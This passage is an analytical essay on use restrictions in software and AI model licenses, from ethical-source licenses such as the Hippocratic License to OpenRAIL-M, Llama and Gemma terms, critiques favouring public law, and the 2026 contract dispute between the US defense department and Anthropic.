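Suppose Ana had published her vehicle counter with no restrictions, then learned that a dictatorship's secret police were using it to follow dissidents. If she had given an officer a copy for that purpose, most people would say she shared the blame for any arrests. Instead, she gave everyone permission to use the program for anything, though she could have guessed that police would want software for monitoring cars. She may even be fixing bugs that they report. On the ethical-source view, permission given to everyone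 in advance is still permission, and someone who can foresee serious harm should withhold it if they would give up little by doing so.

Stallman's comparison with a pen maker fits this case badly, because a pen maker rarely knows who is writing what, while developers sometimes know who is using their software and for what. Jamie Kyle, who worked on Lerna, knew which of its users had contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In Packt Hub's *Lerna relicenses to ban major tech giants*, Kyle describes how hard it was to "sit back and ignore what these companies are doing with my code".

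Ana could also stop publishing the program, stop maintaining it, or remove the features the secret police find useful, but each of these would hurt city planners as much as the police. A license is the only tool she controls that lets her keep giving the program to the planners while refusing it to the police, which seems to me the best argument for ethical licenses.

If the police ignore the license, as Stallman would expect, it has failed to prevent arrests. It has still succeeded if Ana only wanted to avoid consenting to them, because she refused her consent by publishing it. Russ Nelson, a pacifist and founding board member of the Open Source Initiative, made a similar point to the journalist Gasperson in 2006, saying that people who feel strongly about war sometimes do things they know are ineffectual, to make clear that they won't support it.

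The argument from responsibility also gives Ana a reason not to restrict use. If she is responsible for foreseeable misuse, she is presumably also responsible when a hospital worries about her restriction and picks a worse program. So the case for a restriction is strongest when the harm is grave and likely, and when the restriction would deter few harmless users.

### Hacktivismo and the suits against governments

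Hacktivismo was an international group of hackers and human-rights workers who made software for people living under censorship. In November 2002 it released the Hacktivismo Enhanced-Source Software License Agreement, an early and very ambitious attempt to restrict how software is used. The group worried that somebody might hide spyware in a privacy tool and pass it on to the people the tool was supposed to protect. Hacktivismo explained that an open-source license cannot forbid this, because it cannot limit the changes people make.

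The Hacktivismo license bans surveillance code in modified versions. It also bans using the software to violate human rights, monitor individuals or filter published information. Any government with a policy or practice of violating anyone's rights is excluded. Read literally, these terms would stop a school from using the software to block pornography, and they might exclude nearly every government.

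Hacktivismo did not think copyright gave it control over use, so it tried to make a contract with everyone who had a copy. Under its terms, any use of the software counts as acceptance, and users may not give copies to people who haven't accepted. It is unclear whether someone can accept terms they have never seen just by running a program.

Under the license's most unusual terms, a government that uses the software waives its sovereign immunity, and anyone whose rights it violates may sue it for damages. People who sue a foreign government for torture usually fail because of this immunity, which protects states from being sued in other countries' courts. Hacktivismo's press release *License To Chill* named Myanmar and China as governments that would have to keep the software out of their abusive projects or risk being sued by their victims. The waiver applies even if an official used the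 software without authority, but a court might well refuse to enforce it against a state because one police officer downloaded the software.

Hacktivismo was troubled that powerful companies could impose terms on almost everyone without negotiation, and it would not have minded if courts had strictly limited the practice. Until they did, it wanted to use the same method for human rights. It advised most other software authors to choose the GPL, which had a longer record.

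### A sentence against military use

In August 2005, Tiziano Mengotti, posting as dangermouse, announced a "GPL for non military use" for the GPU project, whose program let volunteers pool their computers over the internet. Mengotti was one of the project's lead developers. The restriction was a single sentence, taken from the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that forbade anyone to modify or run the program to harm a human being, or to permit harm "through inaction".

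The idea drew wider attention a year later, most of it critical. Boing Boing's *Adding Asimov's First Law to the GPL* (2006) pointed out that someone who put the software in a pacemaker would violate the license if a bug made the pacemaker fail. A post on the blog Kaedrin noted that armies also deliver disaster aid, so the words about inaction might require them to use the program. Free Software Magazine's *Can the Terms of the GPL Prevent GNU/Linux being used for War?* noted that the sentence never mentions the military.

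Mengotti told Gasperson that open-source systems could steer warplanes and rockets, and that he wanted to make clear he did not allow such uses. He thought people might obey a rule that nobody policed, as amateur radio operators mostly obey the ban on commercial use. His colleague René Tegel was less sure that the sentence belonged in a license. Tegel disliked the Dutch military but was grateful to the armies that had freed the Netherlands from the Nazis.

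The project dropped the sentence on August 19, 2006, because SourceForge, which hosted its code, accepted only open-source licenses, and the project was too small to pay for its own hosting. Members of the Free Software Foundation, which holds the copyright in the GPL's text, had also objected to the altered version. The team withdrew every release from 0.910 to 0.934. According to the GPU Development Team's *GPU, a Global Processing Unit*, the project kept the no-military license on file but licensed the code only under the GPL. The restriction would have denied a military little computing power, since the network usually had 10 to 15 computers online.

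### Lerna's list of names

Kyle's clause, added in August 2018, named 16 organizations instead of using general words like "harm". The list included Microsoft, Palantir and Amazon, as well as UPS and Vermont State Colleges. None of them could buy a license, and they could get off the list only by publicly ending their work with ICE.

Even this list of names was not entirely clear. In *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens*, the licensing lawyer Meeker (2018) objected to the phrase "shall not be granted", which could mean that the companies had never had a license or that they would not get one in future. The clause also gave the companies' "collaboration" with ICE as the reason for the list. Meeker asked what would happen to a listed company that had not collaborated, or had done only what the law required.

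The other lead developers had agreed to the change, but one of them, Daniel Stockman, reversed it within a day. In a statement reproduced in Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, Stockman called the clause unenforceable and said its effects were almost entirely negative. He also removed Kyle from the project, citing earlier violations of its code of conduct. Kyle suspected that Microsoft employees had influenced the decision. Stockman denied this, according to Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*.

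Stockman wanted ICE abolished, but he did not think a license would hurt the agency or its contractors. He was probably right about this license, because earlier versions of Lerna were already available under the permissive MIT license, and companies that had them could keep using them.

### The Hippocratic License

The Hippocratic License, named after the doctors' oath, takes its standards from international human-rights documents. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the first version in 2019, the same year as a protest over the software company Chef's contract with ICE.

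Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v2.1* requires people to use the software in ways consistent with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its Global Compact, a set of principles for business. It also forbids uses that break any applicable law protecting human, labor, privacy, environmental or similar rights. If the developer and a user disagree about the UN principles, an arbitrator decides under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration. If the user refuses to take part, the license ends immediately.

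Version 3.0 followed in October 2021. Sameeul Haque, a lawyer at the nonprofit Corporate Accountability Lab, wrote it with the Organization for Ethical Source, which promotes such licenses. Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License v3.0* (2021) has no arbitration clause and lists specific forbidden acts instead of general principles. These acts include slavery, torture, arbitrary detention, discrimination and interference with workers' right to organize. The license also requires equal pay for equal work. Most entries cite a treaty or declaration. The ban on forced labor, for example, cites Article 4 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

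A developer can add any of 16 optional modules. One excludes companies that extract or sell fossil fuels or minerals. Another excludes companies that the Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions movement targets over Israel, and a third excludes anyone who does business with the Taliban. A fourth requires a company with a board of directors to give 30 percent of the seats to its lower-paid workers.

Version 3.0 also goes well beyond an ordinary use restriction. It extends the license's limits from what people do with the software, as in version 2.1, to their conduct in general, so a company that uses forced labor loses its license even if the software played no part.

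| | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Uses of the software | The licensee's conduct, with or without the software |
| Who settles a dispute | An arbitrator, for disputes about the UN principles | A court, if somebody sues |
| Time to correct a rights violation | None stated | 30 days after notice, but none after a court finding |
| Who can sue | The developer | The developer and people harmed in the supply chain |

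### An accusation of forced labor

A logistics firm plans its deliveries with a route-finding library licensed under version 3.0, without any modules. A labor-rights group reports that the firm's pallet supplier has taken its workers' passports and won't let them leave.

Under version 2.1 the developer would probably have no complaint, because the firm used the library only to plan routes. Version 3.0 forbids the firm from contributing to forced labor, even indirectly. The firm could argue that buying pallets doesn't count as contributing. But under the license the firm also accepts a duty of care toward people affected by its supply chain, and it breaches that duty whenever a supplier violates one of the standards. So if the report is true, the firm is in breach whether or not it knew.

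The process could easily stall before anyone contacts the firm. Nobody has to register to use the library, and the firm runs it on its own servers, so the developer may never learn that the firm has it. The license does not specify who must give notice of a violation. Perhaps the labor-rights group could give it, but the group is even less likely to know what software the firm uses.

If somebody does notify the firm, it has 30 days to remedy "the violation or harm caused by Licensee". The firm might answer that the report is false, or that the pallet company caused the harm. It might also change suppliers, which could satisfy the developer while leaving the workers without wages or passports. The license does not define a remedy, and without an arbitrator only a court can decide whether the firm has done enough.

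If the firm has not fixed the violation after 30 days, it loses its rights in the library, but in practice it can keep using the library until a court orders it to stop. The Organization for Ethical Source describes such an order as the main remedy. Corporate Accountability Lab gives developers free advice but does not litigate for them, so the developer would have to find a lawyer and prove what happened in a pallet factory that may be on another continent.

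The license ends immediately if a court has already found that the licensee violated the standards. A conviction of the pallet company might not count, though, because the clause refers to findings against the licensee. Even if the developer wins, the firm can replace the library and keep buying the same pallets.

The workers may have a more useful claim than the developer, because theirs could bring them compensation, whereas the developer's lawsuit could do little more than make the firm stop using the library. To win a negligence case, the workers would have to show that the firm owed them a duty, that it breached the duty, and that the breach harmed them. The duty may be the hardest part to establish against a distant customer, and Corporate Accountability Lab's *Advancing Ethical Licensing and the Launch of Hippocratic License 3.0* explains that the license creates one by having the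 firm accept it voluntarily. But the workers would need to discover that the firm uses the library, and a court might doubt that the firm took responsibility for their safety when one of its programmers downloaded free code.

### Whether human-rights law makes the terms clear

In 2020, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called an early version of the license broad and subjective. Like the Open Source Initiative, it worried that laws differ between countries. It also said a company might break the license because its customers had violated someone's privacy.

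In his account of version 3.0, Haque replies that societies write down and enforce ethical rules all the time. Illinois has rules of professional conduct for lawyers, and homeowners' associations have rules about loud music at night. He also chose standards that most countries already agree on and whose meaning lawyers have discussed for decades.

That history helps with some of the terms. The logistics firm could probably keep its minimum age for truck drivers, even though version 3.0 forbids age discrimination and states no exceptions, because human-rights bodies have long accepted distinctions that have a good reason. The history helps less where the license departs from the treaties. They mainly bind governments, so Haque changed or omitted some of their language to make the standards fit companies too, and there is less case law on what the changed language means. A developer using version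 3.0 also has only the courts to apply its terms, whereas Illinois has people whose job is to apply its rules to lawyers.

Under version 3.0, a licensee loses all its rights if a court finds any of the ethical standards invalid, so a company that successfully challenged a vague standard could lose the right to use the software. The Organization for Ethical Source says in its FAQ that a court would remove the invalid term and leave the rest of the license in place, but the license provides for that only with its other terms.

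### Acts and fields

The Organization for Ethical Source accepts that the license does not meet the Open Source Definition, and says this is deliberate. A defender could argue that the basic text is milder than the open-source movement fears, because it restricts particular acts rather than fields of endeavor. An army or a mining company may use the software as long as it does not violate the standards.

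This defense fails for several of the modules. The military module excludes any organization that conducts military activities, even lawful ones. The law-enforcement module excludes anyone with a commercial contract with a police agency, which would include a bakery that delivers to a police station. The modules on the Taliban and on Myanmar's junta may also outlast those governments, as Berkeley's restriction on the South African police outlasted apartheid.

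The modules also bring back the problem of accumulating restrictions. A developer can include or leave out each of the 16, which makes 65,536 versions of the license possible, so a company that has read one version cannot know what the next contains. One module requires modified software to carry exactly the same conditions as the original. If two developers both choose that module but differ on any other, nobody can merge their code and distribute the result without special permission.

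One module partly answers the complaint about vagueness by excluding companies whose goods US Customs and Border Protection has blocked on suspicion of forced labor. If the agency had blocked the pallet company's goods, the developer could cite a public order instead of investigating a factory. However, the module is awkwardly worded. It clearly covers affiliates of a company that does business with a blocked supplier, but it is less clear whether it covers that company itself.

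### The movement in 2026

In April 2026 the Organization for Ethical Source still described ethical licensing as in its early stages. It was continuing to develop the Hippocratic License with Corporate Accountability Lab and supporting other licenses, such as software engineer Dawn Wages's At The Root Anti-Racist License. The SPDX license catalog listed version 2.1 of the Hippocratic License but not yet version 3.0. The organization considered version 3.0 enforceable, but acknowledged that it could not be certain until somebody tested it in court.

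## The case for use restrictions on AI models

AI developers who restrict how people use their models share some of the ethical-source movement's reasons, but they also do it because misuse of a model is harder to predict than misuse of ordinary software. Ana's vehicle counter does one job, so she can guess how people might misuse it, whereas a trained model may be good at jobs its developer never considered. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) points out that similar image models can find cancer in a mammogram, recognize faces, or classify people filmed from a drone. Developers also can't test a model as thoroughly as a conventional program, because the model's behavior depends on the data it learned from.

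A developer who worries about misuse can keep the model private. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, and offered its successor, GPT-3, only through its own servers. But then other researchers can't check the work or build on it, and few can afford to repeat it, since GPT-3 reportedly cost over $10 million to train. Small teams may have even less choice. According to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024), a team that can't afford a custom legal agreement often has to release its model with no restrictions or not at all. Four developers interviewed for the paper described wanting to share their work while worrying about what people would do with it. All four had already chosen a license with use restrictions, so they could be expected to see a need for one.

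Contractor and colleagues propose such licenses as an alternative to legislation, which is slow, and to the ethical guidelines many companies have for AI, which outsiders can't enforce. A license can turn a guideline into a promise. For example, they rewrite the Montreal Declaration's principle against using AI to spread lies as a clause that users must accept. They also derive clauses from technical documentation. One weather model was trained only on data from the northeastern United States, so its users would promise not to use it to forecast weather elsewhere. That clause is closer to Sun's nuclear exclusion than to the Hippocratic License because it guards against product failure rather than malicious users. Licenses for AI models have mixed the two purposes ever since.

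Like earlier software licenses, the third option affects only people who care about breaking it. Contractor and colleagues expect companies to care, because their lawyers review licenses and want to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

### The RAIL family

The RAIL Initiative, which began in 2019, promotes Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that forbids certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions.

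The letters at the end of a RAIL license's name show what its restrictions cover: D for data, A for application, M for model and S for source code. A RAIL-MS license, for instance, restricts a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it, or anything they build from it, on any terms that keep the use restrictions. Meta's early licenses for its models OPT-175B and SEER allowed only research, so they could count as RAILs but not as OpenRAILs.

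The "Open" prefix in OpenRAIL does not make a license open source. The BigCode project, which released the code-writing model StarCoder under an OpenRAIL-M license, tells its users this.

### The OpenRAIL-M text

The two best-known OpenRAIL-M licenses are almost identical apart from their preambles and lists of forbidden uses. BigScience (2022), a research collaboration that built the multilingual language model BLOOM, dated its general-purpose license August 18. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, followed four days later.

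Both texts give users a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model. The word "irrevocable" is hard to reconcile with a list of forbidden uses, and neither text has a clause that ends the copyright license of someone who breaks the rules. Users automatically lose the patent rights that came with the model if they sue somebody for patent infringement over it, but they lose no rights automatically if they use it to harass people. The earlier sample license drafted by Contractor and colleagues was much harsher. It let the developer terminate the license, disable the software with instructions installed in advance, and take possession of every copy.

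An OpenRAIL-M licensor could answer that the license gave permission only "subject to the terms", so a violator never had permission for the forbidden use. Whether that argument works depends partly on which terms are conditions and which are covenants. The wording is ambiguous, because paragraph 4 lists "conditions" for distributing the model, while the list of forbidden uses begins "You agree not to".

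Attachment A lists the forbidden uses. BigScience's version has 13 entries, including breaking any law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm people, harassment, and discrimination. It also bans generating information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. The ban on medical advice is stricter than similar rules in many AI companies' policies because it makes no exception for answers a doctor has checked. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide to the text, suggests that people with a harmless use in a forbidden category ask the licensor for permission.

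CompVis kept 11 of the 13 entries. It left out a duty to label machine-generated content and a ban on impersonating people without their consent, which are strange omissions for an image generator. BigScience had given deepfakes as an example of such impersonation. The bans on defamation and harmful falsehoods would still cover many deepfakes, but perhaps not a flattering fake photograph made without the subject's consent.

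Under the pass-through clause in paragraph 4, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs it, tell recipients about the restrictions, and give them a copy of the original license. Running the model on a server for other people counts as distribution, so a company can't avoid the clause by keeping the weights private. The clause does not cover the accompanying source code.

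The definition of a derivative is very broad. It covers a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further for a particular job. It also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the original's outputs to make it perform similarly, even if the new model contains none of the original weights. However, under paragraph 6 the licensor claims no rights in the original model's outputs. Users can therefore publish a poem the model wrote, within the use restrictions, but if they train another model on a million such poems to imitate the first, the restrictions also apply to the new model.

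Paragraph 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise" and to update the model electronically. Users must also make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The right to restrict use remotely is mostly theoretical for a downloaded model, and BigCode acknowledges that its model has no built-in mechanism for doing so.

A revised license for Stable Diffusion from November 2022, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License*, dropped the duty to update, and so did BigCode's license of May 2023. Both kept the right to restrict use remotely. The duty could have spread safety fixes, but it would also have pushed researchers to abandon the version they had used in their experiments.

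### From the developer to the harasser

Suppose a university lab, A, releases a language model under the BigScience license. A company, B, fine-tunes the model to write realistic dialogue and publishes the result. C, a programmer, builds B's version into an app for playwrights. D uses the app to write hundreds of abusive messages and sends them to a former colleague.

| Party | What the party is supposed to promise | To whom |
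|---|---|---|
| A, the lab | Nothing about use. It grants permission and disclaims any warranty. | |
| B, the company | To avoid the forbidden uses, put the restrictions in its own license, supply a copy of A's license, mark the files it changed, and require its users to comply | A |
| C, the programmer | The same, with the restrictions in the app's terms of service | B, and perhaps A |
| D, the app's user | To avoid the forbidden uses, including harassment | C, and perhaps A |

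The table lists "perhaps A" because the license defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model, even through a chatbot. C and D might therefore have obligations directly to A, although neither has dealt with the lab. Whether A could sue either of them depends on contract law and on whether copyright protects weights.

If B and C both passed the restriction on, D has broken a promise to C, but B and C have broken none, because they harassed nobody themselves. If C forgot to put the restrictions in the terms of service, D, like Cara, may have promised nothing.

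Mitchell considered a very similar chain and could not tell who was supposed to stop D. B and C must make the restriction enforceable, but the license doesn't specify who can enforce it, and it doesn't clearly oblige B and C to do so. They must "require" their users to comply, which could mean warning D, threatening to sue, or suing. It is also unclear whether A could sue B for doing nothing, or whether the colleague could sue D under the license. Mitchell would write a stronger license if the aim were to stop abuse. It would oblige B and C to enforce their terms and report suspected violations back up the chain, and it would let the people harmed sue, as version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License does.

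The RAIL Initiative, which sponsors the license, had already taken a different position by leaving enforcement to the licensor's discretion. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because somebody always could. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who could be found and held to account. Discretion also suits a lab that can't afford lawyers, and a duty to sue might scare off companies like B. But it leaves the colleague depending on A, B or C to spend money on a dispute in which they lost nothing.

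Mitchell had noted that "agree" suggests a contract more clearly than "require" or "comply" does. BigCode's license is clearer on this point, because C's users must agree to avoid the forbidden uses. The license also lets C reword the restrictions to fit an existing contract, as long as they serve the same purpose.

### Safety terms and commercial terms

Large companies use similar restrictions, but some combine them with terms that protect their business. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans harmful uses. It also includes terms that have little to do with harm. Products that contain Llama must display "Built with Llama", and any released model that was improved using Llama or its outputs must have a name that begins with "Llama". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta's earlier license for Llama 2 barred users from improving other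 large language models with Llama 2.

A company also needs separate permission from Meta, which Meta may refuse, if its products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4 came out. A startup that grows past 700 million users later does not need permission. The requirement therefore applies only to companies that were already very large, which are the most likely to compete with Meta.

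Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies people and companies based in the European Union a license for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. This exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product built on those models. If A's model were Llama 4, a company in Paris could not take B's place in the chain, but a harasser in Paris could still take D's. The exclusion therefore depends on where people and companies are based rather than how they behave, even though it appears in the same document as the bans on harmful conduct.

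Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover an earlier family of open-weight models, have no user cap or territorial exclusion. They follow OpenRAIL-M closely, and their pass-through clause also calls for "an enforceable provision", so Mitchell's questions apply to them too.

| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 | Gemma before version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | 13, attached to the license | In a separate policy | In a separate policy |
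| User cap | None | 700 million a month | None |
| Territorial exclusion | None | EU licensees, for multimodal models | None |
| What the license makes distributors pass on | The restrictions and a copy of the license | A copy of the license | The restrictions and a copy of the terms |
| Response to a violation | Licensor may restrict use | Meta may end the license, and the user must delete the model | Google may restrict use or end the agreement, and the user must delete the model |

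Chinese developers differ on whether to put use restrictions in their model licenses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that DeepSeek put behavioral-use clauses in the license for its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT license. They also found such clauses in the licenses for Tencent's Hunyuan-large and for MiniMax-01, while Alibaba had released Qwen models without them.

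Google and Meta have moved the same way as DeepSeek. In April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and its older terms now cover only earlier models. In August Meta released a new model, Muse Glimmer, under the same license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese rivals.

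Google's decision is better evidence about behavioral-use clauses than Meta's. Meta dropped its user cap and branding rules along with its use policy, so it is hard to know which of them had put developers off. Google had no such commercial terms to drop. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that developers want clarity and should not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". That suggests Google thought the use restrictions, or at least the unfamiliar document containing them, drove away too many users to be worth keeping. It doesn't show that the restrictions had failed to prevent harm.

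### Custom licenses and a common standard

If every developer wrote its own list of forbidden uses, companies would face the accumulation of restrictions that Stallman warned about. In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven AI licenses and sorted them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but only some covered medical or military uses. Some variation made sense, because a robot can injure people in ways a chatbot can't. The paper therefore recommended "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a shared set of clauses.

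In March 2024, the RAIL Initiative's website began offering a tool for generating licenses. Developers chose whether to allow only research, whether the license was proprietary or open, and whether it covered a model, source code or an application. The tool put ten clauses in every license and let developers add up to 15 more. McDuff and colleagues counted 308 licenses made with it by May 2025. More than half covered models, and nearly half covered source code. The research-only type was the most popular.

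The most common clauses banned deceiving people, breaking the law and creating malware. Developers were least likely to choose clauses about activities that risk death or bodily harm. The paper argues that this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator killing anyone, and it predicts that such clauses will become more common as AI spreads in robotics.

These choices are weak evidence of what developers care about. The tool adds some clauses to every license automatically, so only the optional ones reveal a preference. Only about half of the developers customized their clauses. The count also doesn't show how many of the 308 licenses were used for a published model, although the paper lists several that were, including ones for autonomous driving and medical analysis.

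There is now also a formal standard, IEEE 2840, which the RAIL Initiative worked on with the standards association of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The 2025 paper cites it as recently published and expresses hope that it will make licenses more alike and easier to track. With standard wording, lawyers could recognize a clause they had already studied, even if developers' lists differed. But a standard can't make a court enforce the clauses or help anyone find out that D is sending abusive messages.

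### Whether a license is the right tool

Dodds makes the broadest criticism in *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI*, a response to the 2022 paper. Dodds agrees that licenses matter and that standard terms would help, but thinks they are at best a "sticking plaster". Like Stallman, Dodds expects bad actors to ignore the licenses. Developers have no effective way to see how people use a model, and by the time they discover a violation, most of the harm may have happened. Enforcement only withdraws permission to use the model, which doesn't help the people already harmed. If somebody invents a new kind of misuse, the developer can forbid it in the next license, but existing users can rely on the old one.

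The licenses' supporters concede much of this. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a license against a large corporation, and that unenforced licenses could become another form of empty ethical branding. They suggest publishing lists of violations and finding lawyers to take on repeated violations for free. Three years later, McDuff and colleagues wrote that tools for tracking whether users obey the terms were "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find a restricted model in a product's code but are less good at detecting how people use the product. McDuff and colleagues suggest that marking models and their outputs might eventually help to trace misuse. Otherwise, they expect some developers to try to make their models worse at dangerous tasks.

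Dodds also objects that researchers may be unable to choose these licenses, because their funders require standard open ones or their universities own the work. The 2022 paper's discussion of adoption is mainly about persuading developers and making the licenses easier to use, which wouldn't help a researcher whose funder requires a standard open license.

The two sides disagree mostly about what should come first. Dodds would build institutions and regulation before designing licenses, and treat powerful models somewhat like medicines or pesticides, with trials in controlled settings before wider release. After such trials, a license could be tailored to particular users, or even fully open. Contractor and colleagues see licenses as a complement to legislation that developers can use while governments are still deliberating. But a developer who publishes weights in the meantime can't recall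 them if a later trial goes badly.

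## The case for leaving use limits to public law

Dodds wants regulation to come first because licenses work badly. Some legal scholars would object even if licenses worked well, because a company that writes use restrictions is making rules for the public without answering to it. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes separate good uses of AI from bad ones, with some help from tort law. They concede that regulation can be unreasonable too. But it goes through a political process, whereas a company writes its terms alone, and its interests may not match the public's.

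### The costs of private rules

Safety researchers often test a model's safeguards by trying to break them. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbade users to intentionally circumvent safety measures, with no exception for good-faith research. Henderson and Lemley add that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms by distilling a model. Meta's ban may deter a university but not somebody who wants to write malware, as Stallman would expect.

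Bans on competing do more obvious damage. AI companies train their models on other people's writing, argue that this is fair use, and forbid others to train on the models' output. Henderson and Lemley find this hypocritical, and compare the bans to agreements between rivals not to compete, which often violate antitrust law. Such a ban can have an effect even if nobody sues. A prominent researcher reportedly left Google because the company had trained a model on text from OpenAI's GPT-4, although Google denied doing so and the researcher soon came back. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce their bans on competing long before their bans on harassment, because a competitor costs them money.

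Critics also object that these terms create something like ownership where the law has created none. They suggest it would be bizarre for a dictionary's publisher to control how readers use a word they learned from it. If copyright doesn't cover a model's weights or its answers, a contract that controls copying them gives the company a private copyright that Congress never granted.

Even a well-meant restriction can do harm if every company adopts it. Henderson and Lemley give the example of blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis. A clinic can switch developers if only one has such a ban, but if they all do, the bans have nearly the same effect as a law, even though no legislature passed one.

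Leaving use limits to public law has a drawback in the United States, because the First Amendment prevents lawmakers from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a company can forbid in its terms. Henderson and Lemley are therefore ambivalent, and would like courts to enforce some narrow terms against harmful uses but not bans on competing. People who think the First Amendment protects the right amount of speech will not see this limit on lawmakers as a drawback, because they will not want a few AI companies to restrict more.

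The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to laws against sexual images of real people made without their consent. Almost all licenses for open image models forbid making such images, but Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued anyone for it. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the owners of websites that made these images with modified open models. The city didn't have to show that the owners had accepted a license.

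### Voiding terms and penalizing them

A legislature that wants public law to govern AI may also have to stop companies from using contracts to get around it. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines the terms of 86 AI tools. It covers clauses on copyright, disputes and changes to the terms rather than use restrictions, but its findings are relevant here because a law that lets injured people sue does little for them if they have signed that right away.

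About half of the tools required arbitration, and 47 percent barred class actions. Both figures are lower than an earlier study found for online services generally. A clear majority strictly limited damages, in some cases to $100, $50 or nothing. Most providers could change their terms at any time. One company, Adept AI, had apparently published a template without filling in the blanks for the governing state law and the place of arbitration.

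Newman and Sawicki don't expect better disclosure to help. They cite research in which 0.2 percent of internet users clicked through to the terms, and warn that disclosing an unenforceable term can make people more likely to believe it is valid. They want legislatures or agencies to void certain one-sided terms instead. Their proposal goes further than a bill from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, which would void arbitration clauses and class-action waivers, but only for a new kind of claim about misuse of data.

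Voiding a term may not stop companies from using it or people from obeying it. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and they still deter workers. Newman and Sawicki therefore suggest penalties, such as fines or a presumption of liability, especially for companies that combine several one-sided terms.

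A legislature could apply the same tools to use restrictions, for example by voiding bans on competing while leaving bans on harassment in place. Meta's rule about safety measures would be harder to handle because it covers both researchers and malware writers. Voiding it would free both, so an exception for good-faith research would probably work better.

### The right to refuse

Supporters of use restrictions reply that legislation is slow, as Contractor and colleagues argued when they proposed RAIL licenses. They can also reply that refusing to take part in something is different from outlawing it. A printer who turns down a lawful pamphlet hasn't censored it, since the customer can go to another printer. On this view, public law sets the minimum, and people may hold themselves to stricter standards.

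This reply is fairly weak when a company releases a model to the whole world and then tries to control what strangers do with it. It is stronger when a company and a customer negotiate a contract and either can refuse the terms. A 2026 dispute over such a contract, between the US defense department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested the reply severely.

### The Pentagon's contract terms

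US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with a more permissive usage policy than the public one. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), one of two major rulings on the dispute, records that the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can select and attack a target without a person deciding to.

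Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. At first, the department did not treat the limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on a new department platform, GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI services contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general procurement rule.

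Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. Sun had a similar reason for its nuclear clause. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

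### The designation

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense.

Anthropic received the formal designation in a letter on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the ban into all current and future contracts.

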